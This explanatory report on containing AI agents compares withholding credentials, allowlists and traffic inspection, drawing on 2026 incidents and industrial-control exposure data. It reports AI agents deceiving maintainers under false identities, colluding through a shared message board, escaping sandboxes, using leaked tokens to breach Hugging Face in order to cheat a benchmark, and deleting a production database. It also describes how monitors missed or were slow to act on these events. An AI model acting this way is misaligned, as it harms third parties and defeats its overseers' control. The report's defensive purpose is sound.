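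AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent tries to solve a security challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used virtual machines to isolate the agents from its other systems. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do without them.

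Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened an account and proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It then emailed both maintainers under invented names and used a second account to vouch for the change as if an independent user had reviewed it. The agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026).

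People outside AISI noticed first. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). The agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and used another account to try to discredit him, but the maintainer refused the change. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

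*AI agents met on the real internet* (Herald Business, 2026) reports that AISI itself learned of the problem at 10:56 a.m. on 28 July. AISI's security monitoring had flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. Over the next few days, staff searched the transcripts of all the runs, automatically and by hand, for anything similar.

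This is good evidence for one part of the case for inspection. Withholding AISI's credentials would not have stopped the agents, because they had opened their own accounts, and the alert worked even though nobody had predicted what they would do. But the alert came three days after the activity began, and from general monitoring rather than a system built to watch the evaluation. The agents' use of Tor triggered it, not the malicious code or the false identities. Most of the damage the agents might have done required a person to accept something, which gave people time to refuse.

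AISI had not built a barrier between the agents and the internet, so none failed. Willison found the absence of any network sandboxing the most surprising part of the report. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the incident with others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and concludes that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, calls the experiment reasonable practice but thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

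AISI drew three lessons:

- Evaluators should control internet access more tightly. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.
- Monitoring should follow an evaluation as it runs and be able to flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Evaluation designs should assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and should limit in advance what it could then do. AISI also added checks that each task is solvable as intended, since some of the prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that theirs was not.

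AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it made these changes. It had finished them by 1 October and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### What the grid standard requires

*CIP-015-1*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), will soon legally require North American electricity companies to monitor traffic inside their control networks. It applies to control systems that NERC classes as high-impact, and to medium-impact systems that have a network connection from outside their security perimeter. Companies must collect data on network activity, detect anomalies in it and evaluate them to decide what to do. They must also keep the data on each anomaly at least until they have dealt with it, and protect the data from unauthorized deletion or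 change.

The standard requires companies to detect anomalies but lets them choose how to respond, so they don't have to block any commands. They also don't have to keep data unrelated to an anomaly. If a detector classed a harmful speed change as normal, a company could delete the record of it and still comply. An operator that wants a full history of an agent's commands therefore has to keep more data than the standard requires.

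When FERC approved the standard in 2025, it also ordered NERC to extend it. The first version covers traffic inside the security perimeter, but an attacker could take over a system outside it that controls access, such as an authentication server, and then enter as a trusted sender. A compromised relay could get past a pump's gateway in the same way. NERC responded with CIP-015-2, which extends coverage to firewalls, authentication gateways and the systems that control doors and badges. FERC approved it on 10 August 2026.

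According to Dragos's *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), enforcement of the NERC standard begins on 1 October 2028, for control centres, and the last enforcement date is 1 October 2031, almost nine years after FERC first ordered such a standard. Only 46% of the industrial sites Dragos assessed had adequate network monitoring, but Dragos sells monitoring, so it has an interest in that figure, and the sites may not be typical. The standard doesn't apply to water companies, so the owner of pump 2 would have to adopt its methods voluntarily.

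Governments have so far offered mostly advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, tells organizations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and warns them not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It covers tests of agents' cyber abilities but not agents in everyday use.

### Blocking or alerting when a machine moves within seconds

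An alarm can't undo a movement that has already happened. The motorized valve that Zhan and colleagues used for comparison finishes moving within two seconds. A detector like the one in *ProvICS*, which judges traffic a minute at a time, might not report the command until long after the valve had closed. AISI's staff responded within minutes, which is quick for people but would still have been too late. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, says more generally in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after the fact will not be enough on its own.

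Blocking avoids the delay because the filter checks each command before passing it on, but the check must be fast enough for normal operation. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) tested a detector built into a controller, using 500 requests for each of eight Modbus operations. The response times were a small fraction of the 50 milliseconds that the example oil and gas facility allowed for a control action, and the detector caused no measurable delay in the controller's real-time work. The test covered detection and did not measure blocking, but comparing a function code and a value with a short list of rules should not take much longer.

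Mistakes are thus a bigger obstacle to blocking than speed is. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a detector deliberately designed to mark Modbus messages for a person to review and never block them, so a false alarm mostly takes up analysts' time and attention. If the same detector could block messages, a false alarm might stop a legitimate command. At the false-alarm rate in *ProvICS*, the company would run that risk in about 20 separate minutes a day.

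It makes sense, then, to block with fixed rules and to alert with statistical detectors. A write to a controller that should only receive reads, or a speed of 100% where the limit is 60%, is easy to recognize and rarely legitimate. An odd rhythm in the traffic is much harder to interpret and usually has an innocent cause. After finding that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic added tools that detect and block such behaviour. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that these tools stopped all the known cases in tests. New cases would be a harder test, and Anthropic also restricted live internet access until it could establish that the safeguards were reliable.

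Alerts are still useful when harm takes time or when the agent has to take other steps first. A tank may take hours to overflow, so an engineer alerted in the first ten minutes can still stop the pump. An agent that doesn't know the site may first have to search for devices or guess a password, as Claude did at Monterrey, and an alert at that stage comes before any command. Neither alert helps if the agent's first unusual message is a well-formed command to close a valve.

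A company that chooses to block traffic must also decide whether a broken filter should stop all traffic or let it all through. Stopping it prevents the agent from doing harm through the connection, but engineers can't reach the pump that way either. Letting it through keeps the pump running but leaves it unprotected. For the weekly electricity report, stopping all traffic would do little more than delay the report. For a connection that staff use to control pumps during a flood, the company would probably let traffic through and send someone to the station.

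## Devices and brokers that require no credential, or accept the wrong one

Withholding credentials from an agent protects a machine only if the machine, or a relay in front of it, checks them. The basic Modbus link between the gateway and the controller at pump 2 has no such check, so on that link the water company has nothing to withhold. Other equipment has a check that lets the wrong people through. There are four cases:

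- A device or broker accepts commands from anyone who can reach it.
- A device has a password, but it is still the default, which anyone can look up.
- The owner or installer chose a private password but used it at several sites, so whoever learns it at one can log in at the others.
- A valid credential gives its holder more access than the issuer intended.

In the incidents below, people broke into the equipment or stumbled into it, so anything they suggest about a sandboxed agent is an inference.

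### Industrial protocols without authentication

Modbus is one of many industrial protocols that don't authenticate the sender of a command. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) describes 15 protocols that the security company Bitsight tracks across the internet. IEC 104, which grid operators use to control substations and circuit breakers, has no authentication of its own. Fuel-tank gauges often have no login. Most utilities that use DNP3, a common protocol in North American water and electricity networks, run it without authentication.

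Almost all of these protocols have secure versions. MeriTalk quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as saying that these have been available for over two decades, but few sites use them. Umbelino attributes this partly to engineers' reluctance to touch equipment that works, and partly to the hardware, which is costly and can stay in service for 20 to 30 years.

Putting a gateway that authenticates senders in front of the old protocol is cheaper than replacing the hardware. At pump 2, this would give the company a credential to withhold. But Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that such a gateway doesn't protect communications outside its coverage. An agent that got onto the controller's side of the gateway, for example through a maintenance laptop, could still send commands without authenticating.

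In July 2026 attackers reached internet-facing controllers at water utilities in at least seven US states, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). They changed the controllers' network addresses and locked operators out by "turning on and setting passwords", so some of the controllers evidently had no password before the attack. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, and CISA (2026) also reports boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. CISA later confirmed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Attackers usually targeted controllers connected directly to cellular modems.

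Reading the commands might not have exposed every such attack. FBI, CISA and partner agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attackers who used the makers' programming software to connect to misconfigured controllers. Some of their changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic. Engineers use the same software for legitimate work, so the form of the commands would have done little to help a filter detect the attack. The connections came from rented servers abroad, which was a better clue.

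For a sandboxed agent, a destination allowlist is the better safeguard here, since an agent that writes pump reports has no reason to contact a controller directly. But the allowlist protects the controller only from that agent, and it doesn't stop commands sent through the monitoring website.

Only makers and standards bodies can add authentication to a protocol, but owners have more control over access. CISA recommends taking controllers off the public internet, turning on their password protection and accepting remote connections only from known computers. Owners first have to know that a connection exists, and CISA warns that operators, vendors and system integrators may have installed cellular modems without documenting them.

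### How many industrial devices are exposed

Several companies scan the internet for industrial equipment, and their results are hard to compare. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) and Umbelino both report well over 100,000 exposed systems, while Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* found 179. Cheek's *427 or 4 Devices?* (2026), a study for the security company Flare, covers only the UK but explains much of the difference between these counts.

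| Source | What the source counted | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Hosts with industrial services, early 2026 | World | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino | Network addresses per month for 15 protocols, 2025 | World | About 180,000 |
| Comparitech | Modbus devices that were probably genuine | World | 179 |
| Cheek | Industrial and related access equipment, after exclusions, 2026 | UK | 564 |

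The figures differ partly because they count different things. Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) counts services, and one host can run several. Censys now puts the 2024 figure at about 129,000 hosts. Umbelino counts addresses, which often change for this equipment, so a device can appear more than once. Umbelino therefore prefers monthly totals to yearly ones, which would exaggerate the number of devices exposed at any moment.

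Scans can also miss devices. On British mobile networks, one scanning platform found 67 cellular routers, and 61 of them appeared nowhere else in Cheek's data. Cheek suggests that the routers go on and offline, so a platform detects them only if it scans while they are online.

The wording of a query can matter even more. Cheek searched one platform for everything in the UK that answered a Modbus request and got 427 results. A search on another platform for the most common product names returned four devices. Both counts were correct, because a Modbus device doesn't have to identify itself. Most of the British devices replied with an error message that showed only that they used Modbus.

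Some of the apparent devices are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract and study attackers. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) looked for real and fake industrial systems in scan data that, according to SecurityWeek, covered roughly 150,000 devices in 175 countries. SC Media's *Elevated cyberattack exposure of ICS instances found* reports that the share of honeypots rose from almost 15% in April 2024 to 25% in January 2025.

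A worldwide rate like this can't correct a national count, because rates differ between countries. For one brand of cellular router, Cheek found that emulators made up 77% of the British results but 16% of the Canadian ones. Overall, Cheek removed 45% of the British results. These included 271 genuine gateways that belonged to one hosting company and were its own product rather than equipment at customers' sites.

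Comparitech received 311 responses and discarded emulators, cloud systems and devices whose readings fluctuated implausibly, which left 179. This filtering doesn't explain the low initial count, since Cheek found more Modbus results in the UK alone, and Umbelino attributes about half of the 180,000 addresses to Modbus and one building-automation protocol. Comparitech's figure makes more sense as a sample than as a world total, although the company describes its scan as internet-wide.

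None of these totals measures how many machines a stranger could operate. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* (2025) reports on nearly 400 control screens for US water facilities that the company found online in October 2024. Some required a login, others let visitors look but not change anything, and 40 gave full control to anyone with a browser. Even full access to a controller may not let a stranger operate a machine, since some controllers only monitor equipment. In the UK, only 26 of Cheek's 564 hosts were controllers, while 273 were building-automation systems and 110 were cellular routers.

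Owners can fix a problem quickly once they hear about it, as they did with the water screens. Censys told the EPA and the vendor, and 24% of the systems were secure within nine days. By May 2025 fewer than 6% were still open or viewable without a login. It helped that all the screens used the same vendor's software. But about 70% of the hosts in Censys' 2026 count are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration often names the telecommunications company instead of the equipment's owner. Cheek could trace only 11 of the 564 British hosts to a named organization.

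Someone setting up a sandbox doesn't need to settle these disputes, because a short allowlist excludes exposed devices however many there are.

### Message brokers open to anyone

Open message brokers are more numerous than exposed controllers. In early 2026, more than 650,000 hosts on the internet ran MQTT, according to Censys' *Unauthenticated Message Queues are a Problem*. More than 480,000 of them let clients connect without a credential, and 407,000 let those clients subscribe to messages. Censys then waited up to a minute for messages from each open broker and received at least one from 28,595 of them.

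These figures are approximate at best. Censys gives 429,084 brokers in South Korea that allowed anonymous subscriptions, which is more than its total for the world. In March 2020, Shadowserver's *Open MQTT Report* (2020) found 41,558 brokers that allowed anonymous access. The number may well have grown since then, but counts from two different scanning projects can't show by how much.

For operating a machine, a stranger's ability to publish messages matters more than the ability to read them. Censys did not report how many brokers let strangers publish, and it notes that a broker may restrict publishing more tightly than reading. If the water company's broker accepted anonymous publishers on the topic for pump 2, the agent could send speed commands even if the company refused it an account on the broker. An allowlist at the sandbox would prevent this if the agent had no legitimate reason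 to contact the broker.

A broker's operator can block strangers from connecting, but Censys suspects that many organizations don't know their brokers are public. It found a drone-monitoring system for prisons that used similar messaging software to send live data to anyone who connected, and thought the prisons might not know that their vendor used that software.

### Default passwords at Polish energy sites

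On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at Polish energy companies. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer security teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms. Each farm had a combined firewall and remote-access gateway that accepted logins from the internet without a second factor. The attackers obtained administrator rights on these gateways. CERT Polska could not recover complete logs because the attackers had reset the gateways, but some of the gateways had been seriously vulnerable in the past, in certain cases for long periods.

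Much of the equipment behind the gateways still had default credentials. The attackers used these to disable the controllers through which grid operators monitor and control the farms, and the servers that connect older equipment to the network. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and couldn't control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access that they might have interrupted generation, although losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time.

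The best evidence that passwords help comes from the computers that displayed the state of the substations. Some still had the installer's default password, which the attackers already knew and used to log in and destroy data. Others had a different password, which the attackers tried and failed to break, and those computers suffered no damage. CERT Polska doesn't say how many computers were in each group, and the groups may have differed in other ways, but such a direct comparison is rare outside a laboratory.

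Newer software for one make of controller could also verify that an update came from the manufacturer, but installers had to enable this feature and none at the farms had. If the installers had followed the relay manufacturer's recommendations, the relays' default account would have been disabled automatically. CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a guide for buyers of industrial equipment, argues that owners find it difficult and costly to defend products whose makers did not build security in.

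The attackers also targeted a large heat and power plant that day, using privileged accounts they had obtained there to spread a program that overwrites files. Security software on the plant's computers had planted decoy files, and it halted the program on more than 100 machines when the decoys began to change. A modified version also failed later that day. The attackers tried to overwrite server disks by other means too, and CERT Polska found traces of permanent data destruction on one server. The security software watched what programs did to files on each computer and did not inspect network traffic, so its success here is evidence for a third kind of defence, separate from withholding credentials and inspecting traffic.

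### The turbine in the follow-up report

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) reported an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. The attackers stopped industrial controllers there, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system and interrupted the plant's combined production of heat and electricity. The operators restored the controllers from backups, and customers' supplies continued. The first report had given the impression that the attackers cut communications and destroyed data without stopping any energy production.

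The attackers had reached the plant through one of the wind farms. The farm and the plant both had equipment on a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites. The network's configuration let any device on it connect to any other. At the plant, the attackers found a controller that they could reach from this network and whose "admin" account still had the default password. From that controller, they could reach the plant's others.

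Good passwords on other devices did not protect the plant. The attackers tried several times to log in to its firewall and failed, but by then they were already inside the network. At the wind farm, the company that installed the mobile router had changed the default password, but the attackers got in anyway. CERT Polska could not determine whether they had learned the new password or exploited a flaw in the router.

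Network monitoring might have caught the attackers earlier. They scanned the private mobile network from 18 December and the plant's own network on 21 December, eight days before the shutdown. When the turbine stopped, the plant at first blamed maintenance contractors and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks.

Nine days before CERT Polska published these findings, the FBI and EPA recommended that US water utilities consider private mobile networks as protection. The advice is reasonable if the network isolates its devices from one another, but the Polish network didn't. CERT Polska's surveys suggest that this lack of isolation was common in Poland. CERT Polska recommends that plants trust a private mobile network no more than the internet unless they can verify its security.

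A default password is hard to withhold from an agent, because the model may already have learned it from a published manual. Claude's guesses at Monterrey included the vendor's defaults. Inspecting traffic at the sandbox can stop the agent from contacting a device's login page, unless that page is a permitted destination. If it is, a filter has to recognize the login itself as forbidden, since a correct default password produces an ordinary successful login. An alarm that counts failed logins might have detected the attackers at the Polish computers where the password kept them out, but missed them at the computers where they knew it.

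The plant could have changed the default password on its controller in a few minutes. The grid operator was responsible for separating devices on the private mobile network from one another. Manufacturers can force users to change the default password at first login, as the maker of the wind farm's router did.

### One password for several sites

Even a strong password may give an attacker access to several sites if they share it. CERT Polska has information that energy facilities commonly reuse accounts and passwords, and thinks this may have helped the attackers move from one farm to the next. It could not confirm this because the gateways' logs were gone.

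Sites tend to share passwords and other weaknesses because the same contractor set them up. The FBI and EPA noticed similar third-party network setups at several of the water utilities, and these similarities may have let the attackers repeat their successes. Umbelino expects a mistake at one facility to recur at every other site the same contractor equipped.

Shared passwords also make the water company's records misleading, because an agent listed as having access to one station may be able to control several. To deny credentials properly, the company would have to know everywhere each password works.

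An allowlist at the sandbox partly makes up for stations that accept the same password. If the list names only pump 2's station, an agent with the password can't use it at the others. But if the agent reaches all the stations through one remote-access gateway, every connection has the same destination, and traffic inspection is needed to tell the stations apart. Giving each station its own credentials is still the better fix. The owner can order this, although the contractor may have to make the change and keep track of the new passwords.

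### A valid token for 7,000 vacuums

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code to work out how the vacuum's app communicated with DJI's servers, then connected with his own device's token (DroneXL, 2026). The servers gave him access to about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026), his access included live camera feeds, microphones and maps of people's homes.

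Azdoufal used a genuine token that he had not stolen or guessed, although Zhan and colleagues attribute this breach to compromised credentials. The breach happened because DJI's message broker checked that he was a customer but not which device's topics he was allowed to read. DJI pointed out that the connections were encrypted. Encryption protects messages from outsiders on the way to the server, but the broker was delivering them to Azdoufal as a legitimate client.

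DroneXL also says he drove strangers' vacuums, but its technical details are about reading messages. As with the open brokers, permission to read messages doesn't prove permission to send commands. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* calls the fault a "backend validation issue" and says the company found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data.

The case shows a weakness in relying on withheld credentials. A Romo owner might have given a sandboxed agent the token for one vacuum so that it could schedule the cleaning. The owner would have followed the principle of least privilege as far as anyone outside DJI could, but the agent would still have had access to thousands of homes. The owner could have prevented this only by withholding the token, and then the agent couldn't have scheduled the cleaning.

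Inspection at the sandbox could have helped if the inspector had decrypted the connection and restricted the agent to topics belonging to its owner's vacuum. Writing that rule requires knowing how DJI names its topics, which Azdoufal needed an AI system to work out. A destination allowlist would not have been enough, because DJI's server would have been on it. An alarm on message volume would have been easier to set up. Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes, or about 185 a second, which is surely far more than one vacuum sends. But a single command to a neighbour's vacuum would not have triggered the alarm.

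Only DJI could repair the fault. The company says it found the flaw during an internal review in late January, and that two researchers later reported it through its bug bounty programme. DroneDJ (2026) notes that this sequence differs slightly from other accounts. DJI deployed updates on 8 and 10 February. According to DroneXL, DJI told The Verge that the flaw was fixed, but shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still visible because the first update had not reached all the servers.

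The owners couldn't make the broker check permissions, and most of them probably didn't know that it wasn't checking. Once DJI corrected its servers, they didn't have to do anything. By contrast, the owner of an exposed pump controller can usually disconnect it or set a password, but somebody has to find the owner first.

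## Credentials the agent finds, creates or buys

Suppose the controller at pump 2 does require a password and checks it properly. The water company can keep that password out of the sandbox when it sets up the reporting agent, but the agent may still get a credential later. It could find one in a file it can access or on a public web page, break into a system and make itself an administrator there, open an account as any customer would, or pay someone for access. In 2026 AI agents did all of these except pay for access, and one tried to find money for a phone number it needed to open an account. These incidents involved computer systems, not machinery, so applying them to pumps is an inference.

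### A token in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS and the backups stored with it. PocketOS makes software used mainly by car rental companies. The agent made a single request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, writing as lifeof_jer.

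According to a summary on bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine job on a test version of the system when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, went looking for a token, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Somebody had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live storage and asked for no confirmation. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both say the data is back, though the disruption lasted about 30 hours.

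The deletion would have been prevented if PocketOS had kept the token out of files the agent could read, or if Railway had refused to let a token made for managing domains delete anything else. Restricting what the token can do is more dependable because nobody has to remember where every copy is. If the water company's agent found a token for the monitoring website in an old script, it could use the token to change pump speeds unless the token was read-only.

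A destination allowlist would probably not have helped PocketOS, since an agent that works on systems hosted by Railway likely needs access to Railway. A filter that blocked all requests to delete storage would have helped, but only if someone had anticipated the need for that rule.

### One login for many agents

The most serious incident of the year began with a login that OpenAI had deliberately given its agents. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection and could install software packages only through an internal server. Many workloads shared the same login for that server.

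According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in earlier training runs had begun misusing the server in May. One agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. The shared login let them write to the server, so they did this without exploiting any flaw.

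On 26 June agents combined the shared login with a flaw in the server to get administrator rights. They then created two administrator accounts of their own. OpenAI discovered the compromise on 5 July, after the agents' heavy activity made the server fail. The company revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login from new workloads and rebuilt the server.

This kept the agents out for about two days. OpenAI had correctly withheld the login, but the rebuilt server still accepted some requests without one, the same weakness as an open message broker at a pumping station. By 8 July agents were using the server to exchange messages again, and on 9 July it issued anonymous clients tokens that were valid for a year.

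The agents left the sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server, which had the internet connection they lacked.

### Fourteen tokens in a public dataset

Once online, the agents looked for the answers to their tests. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset hosted there. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the tokens on the message board for other agents to use.

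OpenAI could not have withheld these tokens, because they belonged to strangers who had published them by mistake. Before that, agents had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May and, on 9 July, a login for another storage service in a public archive of pasted text. According to OpenAI (2026), its models used exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts at four other services. The agents relayed outgoing traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the other two.

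OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces reasoning in which an agent noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token and called this "arguably unauthorized". The agent continued because it was still seeking the solution.

On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its own credentials. Agents later ran commands on 41 servers and gained full control of at least one. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, code repositories, messaging system and virtual private network, and downloaded four private code repositories. The 14 user tokens gave the agents only ordinary users' rights, while the far more powerful credentials came from servers that held them for legitimate work.

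Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sorted through its security alerts and that a correlation between several alerts revealed the compromise. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. When it published this account on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

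*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over less than five days. The company concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym or a related benchmark.

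In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the models had taken the solutions from Hugging Face's production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, Hugging Face later found that the agents had reached a smaller internal database but never the main one, which accepted connections only over private links and from listed addresses. These restrictions therefore protected the main database from an intruder that had stolen many production credentials.

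The same kind of restriction failed to protect the code repositories. The agents had taken a key that enrolled machines in Hugging Face's private network, and they used it to connect an outside computer that could then reach the repositories. A water company that accepts pump commands only from its own network would have the same weakness if a copyable key could add a new machine to that network.

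### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three times between late June and the end of the incident.

| Date | What raised the alarm | How staff responded | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of ports, the numbered entry points to a computer's services, inside the research network | They traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that stopping the run was not required | They kept using their administrator rights until the server failed on 4 July |
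| 5 July | The failure of the package server | They took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | They regained internet access by 8 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests concerning identities and permissions | They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later | They read 956 stored secrets and created another administrator account before the runs stopped |

The detector worked on 27 June, and the responders correctly identified the evaluation and its use of the server as a message board. The mistake was deciding to let the run continue, a day after the agents had become administrators. In late May, a separate team had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not realize that the message board existed or how much it mattered, so they fixed the server's known flaws and let the evaluations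 resume on 7 July.

The decisive alert, on 19 July, concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says these attacks were not part of the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Investigators connected the two on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

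The stolen secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The agents read the secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert. That delay was damaging for a company trying to protect data. If the agents had instead found a credential for a pump, they could have changed its speed many times before anyone stopped them.

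OpenAI's monitoring detected what its rules about credentials had failed to prevent, and people who favour traffic inspection can fairly cite this. But the alert that led to the shutdown came from monitoring account and permission activity, and didn't depend on reading the content of outgoing messages. An operator that relies on withholding credentials would want the same alert.

### What OpenAI changed

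On 20 July, OpenAI first denied the research sandboxes all outbound network access, and it later removed the package server from that environment. Under the new design, high-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service for specific tasks. Firewalls outside the sandbox enforce this, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits.

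High-risk code now has to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it more strictly from the physical one. Each of these workloads has two sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster, so that a flaw in one should not let the code out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. This change is the most relevant to relays, because the package server had been a shared service with more access than the agents that used it.

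The changes to monitoring partly address the mistake of 27 June. OpenAI now runs monitors that read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the run continued despite an unresolved concern. OpenAI is also building tools to stop evaluations across the company, and automatic shutdowns that take effect if nobody answers.

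OpenAI says its current monitors of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it had learned about this behaviour. Anthropic tested similar monitors of its own on one of the incidents described below, and they would have missed it because they judged from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

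### Narrower and shorter-lived credentials

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of what the agents did once they could run code at Hugging Face. It recommends the same defenses used against human attackers, including least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring the accounts that machines use.

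The incident illustrates the value of least privilege, because the damage agents did with stolen credentials depended on what those credentials allowed. One agent took temporary credentials from a Hugging Face server and tried to list other parts of the cluster and read its secrets. The system refused because the credentials covered only that server and its workload. Elsewhere, agents found a credential for a tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. They went from running code in one workload to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

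Expiry is most useful against credentials that leaked some time ago. If the 14 user tokens had expired before 10 July, the agent could not have used them. Expiry is less useful while an intruder still controls the machine that receives the replacements. Some of the credentials stolen from Hugging Face were already temporary, and an agent that could read one could presumably read its replacement. Expiry would then limit how long the agent could keep using stolen credentials after Hugging Face removed the agent from the server.

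The owner of a leaked credential often can't cancel it promptly because they don't know it leaked. The service that issued it may be better able to find it. Hugging Face, for example, could in principle search its public datasets for its own tokens and cancel any it found. That search might have missed these 14 tokens, since OpenAI says the agent "reconstructed" them, which suggests they were not in their normal form. Requiring tokens to be replaced regularly would have limited their use even if nobody had found them.

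For pump 2, the company could have the monitoring website issue the agent a new read-only token for each report and cancel it an hour later. The controller is harder because, if it supports only a fixed password, an engineer has to change that password by hand and update every legitimate system that uses it. A gateway in front of the controller could require short-lived credentials instead, and the fixed password would then work only on the link behind the gateway.

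An allowlist also gives some protection against published passwords. If a contractor accidentally posts a remote-access login on a public website, a reporting agent confined to the monitoring website cannot read the post or contact the remote-access service. But a document the agent reads could contain an engineer's login for the monitoring website, either by accident or because an attacker put it there. The allowlist would permit a request made with that login, and only the website's account rules or a filter that inspects requests could stop it.

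### Accounts and keys the agents made for themselves

Replacing a stolen password doesn't remove an account that the thief has created. When OpenAI's staff cleaned up the package server on 20 July, they deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The server accepted these accounts as valid, but a list of the secrets OpenAI had issued would not have included their credentials.

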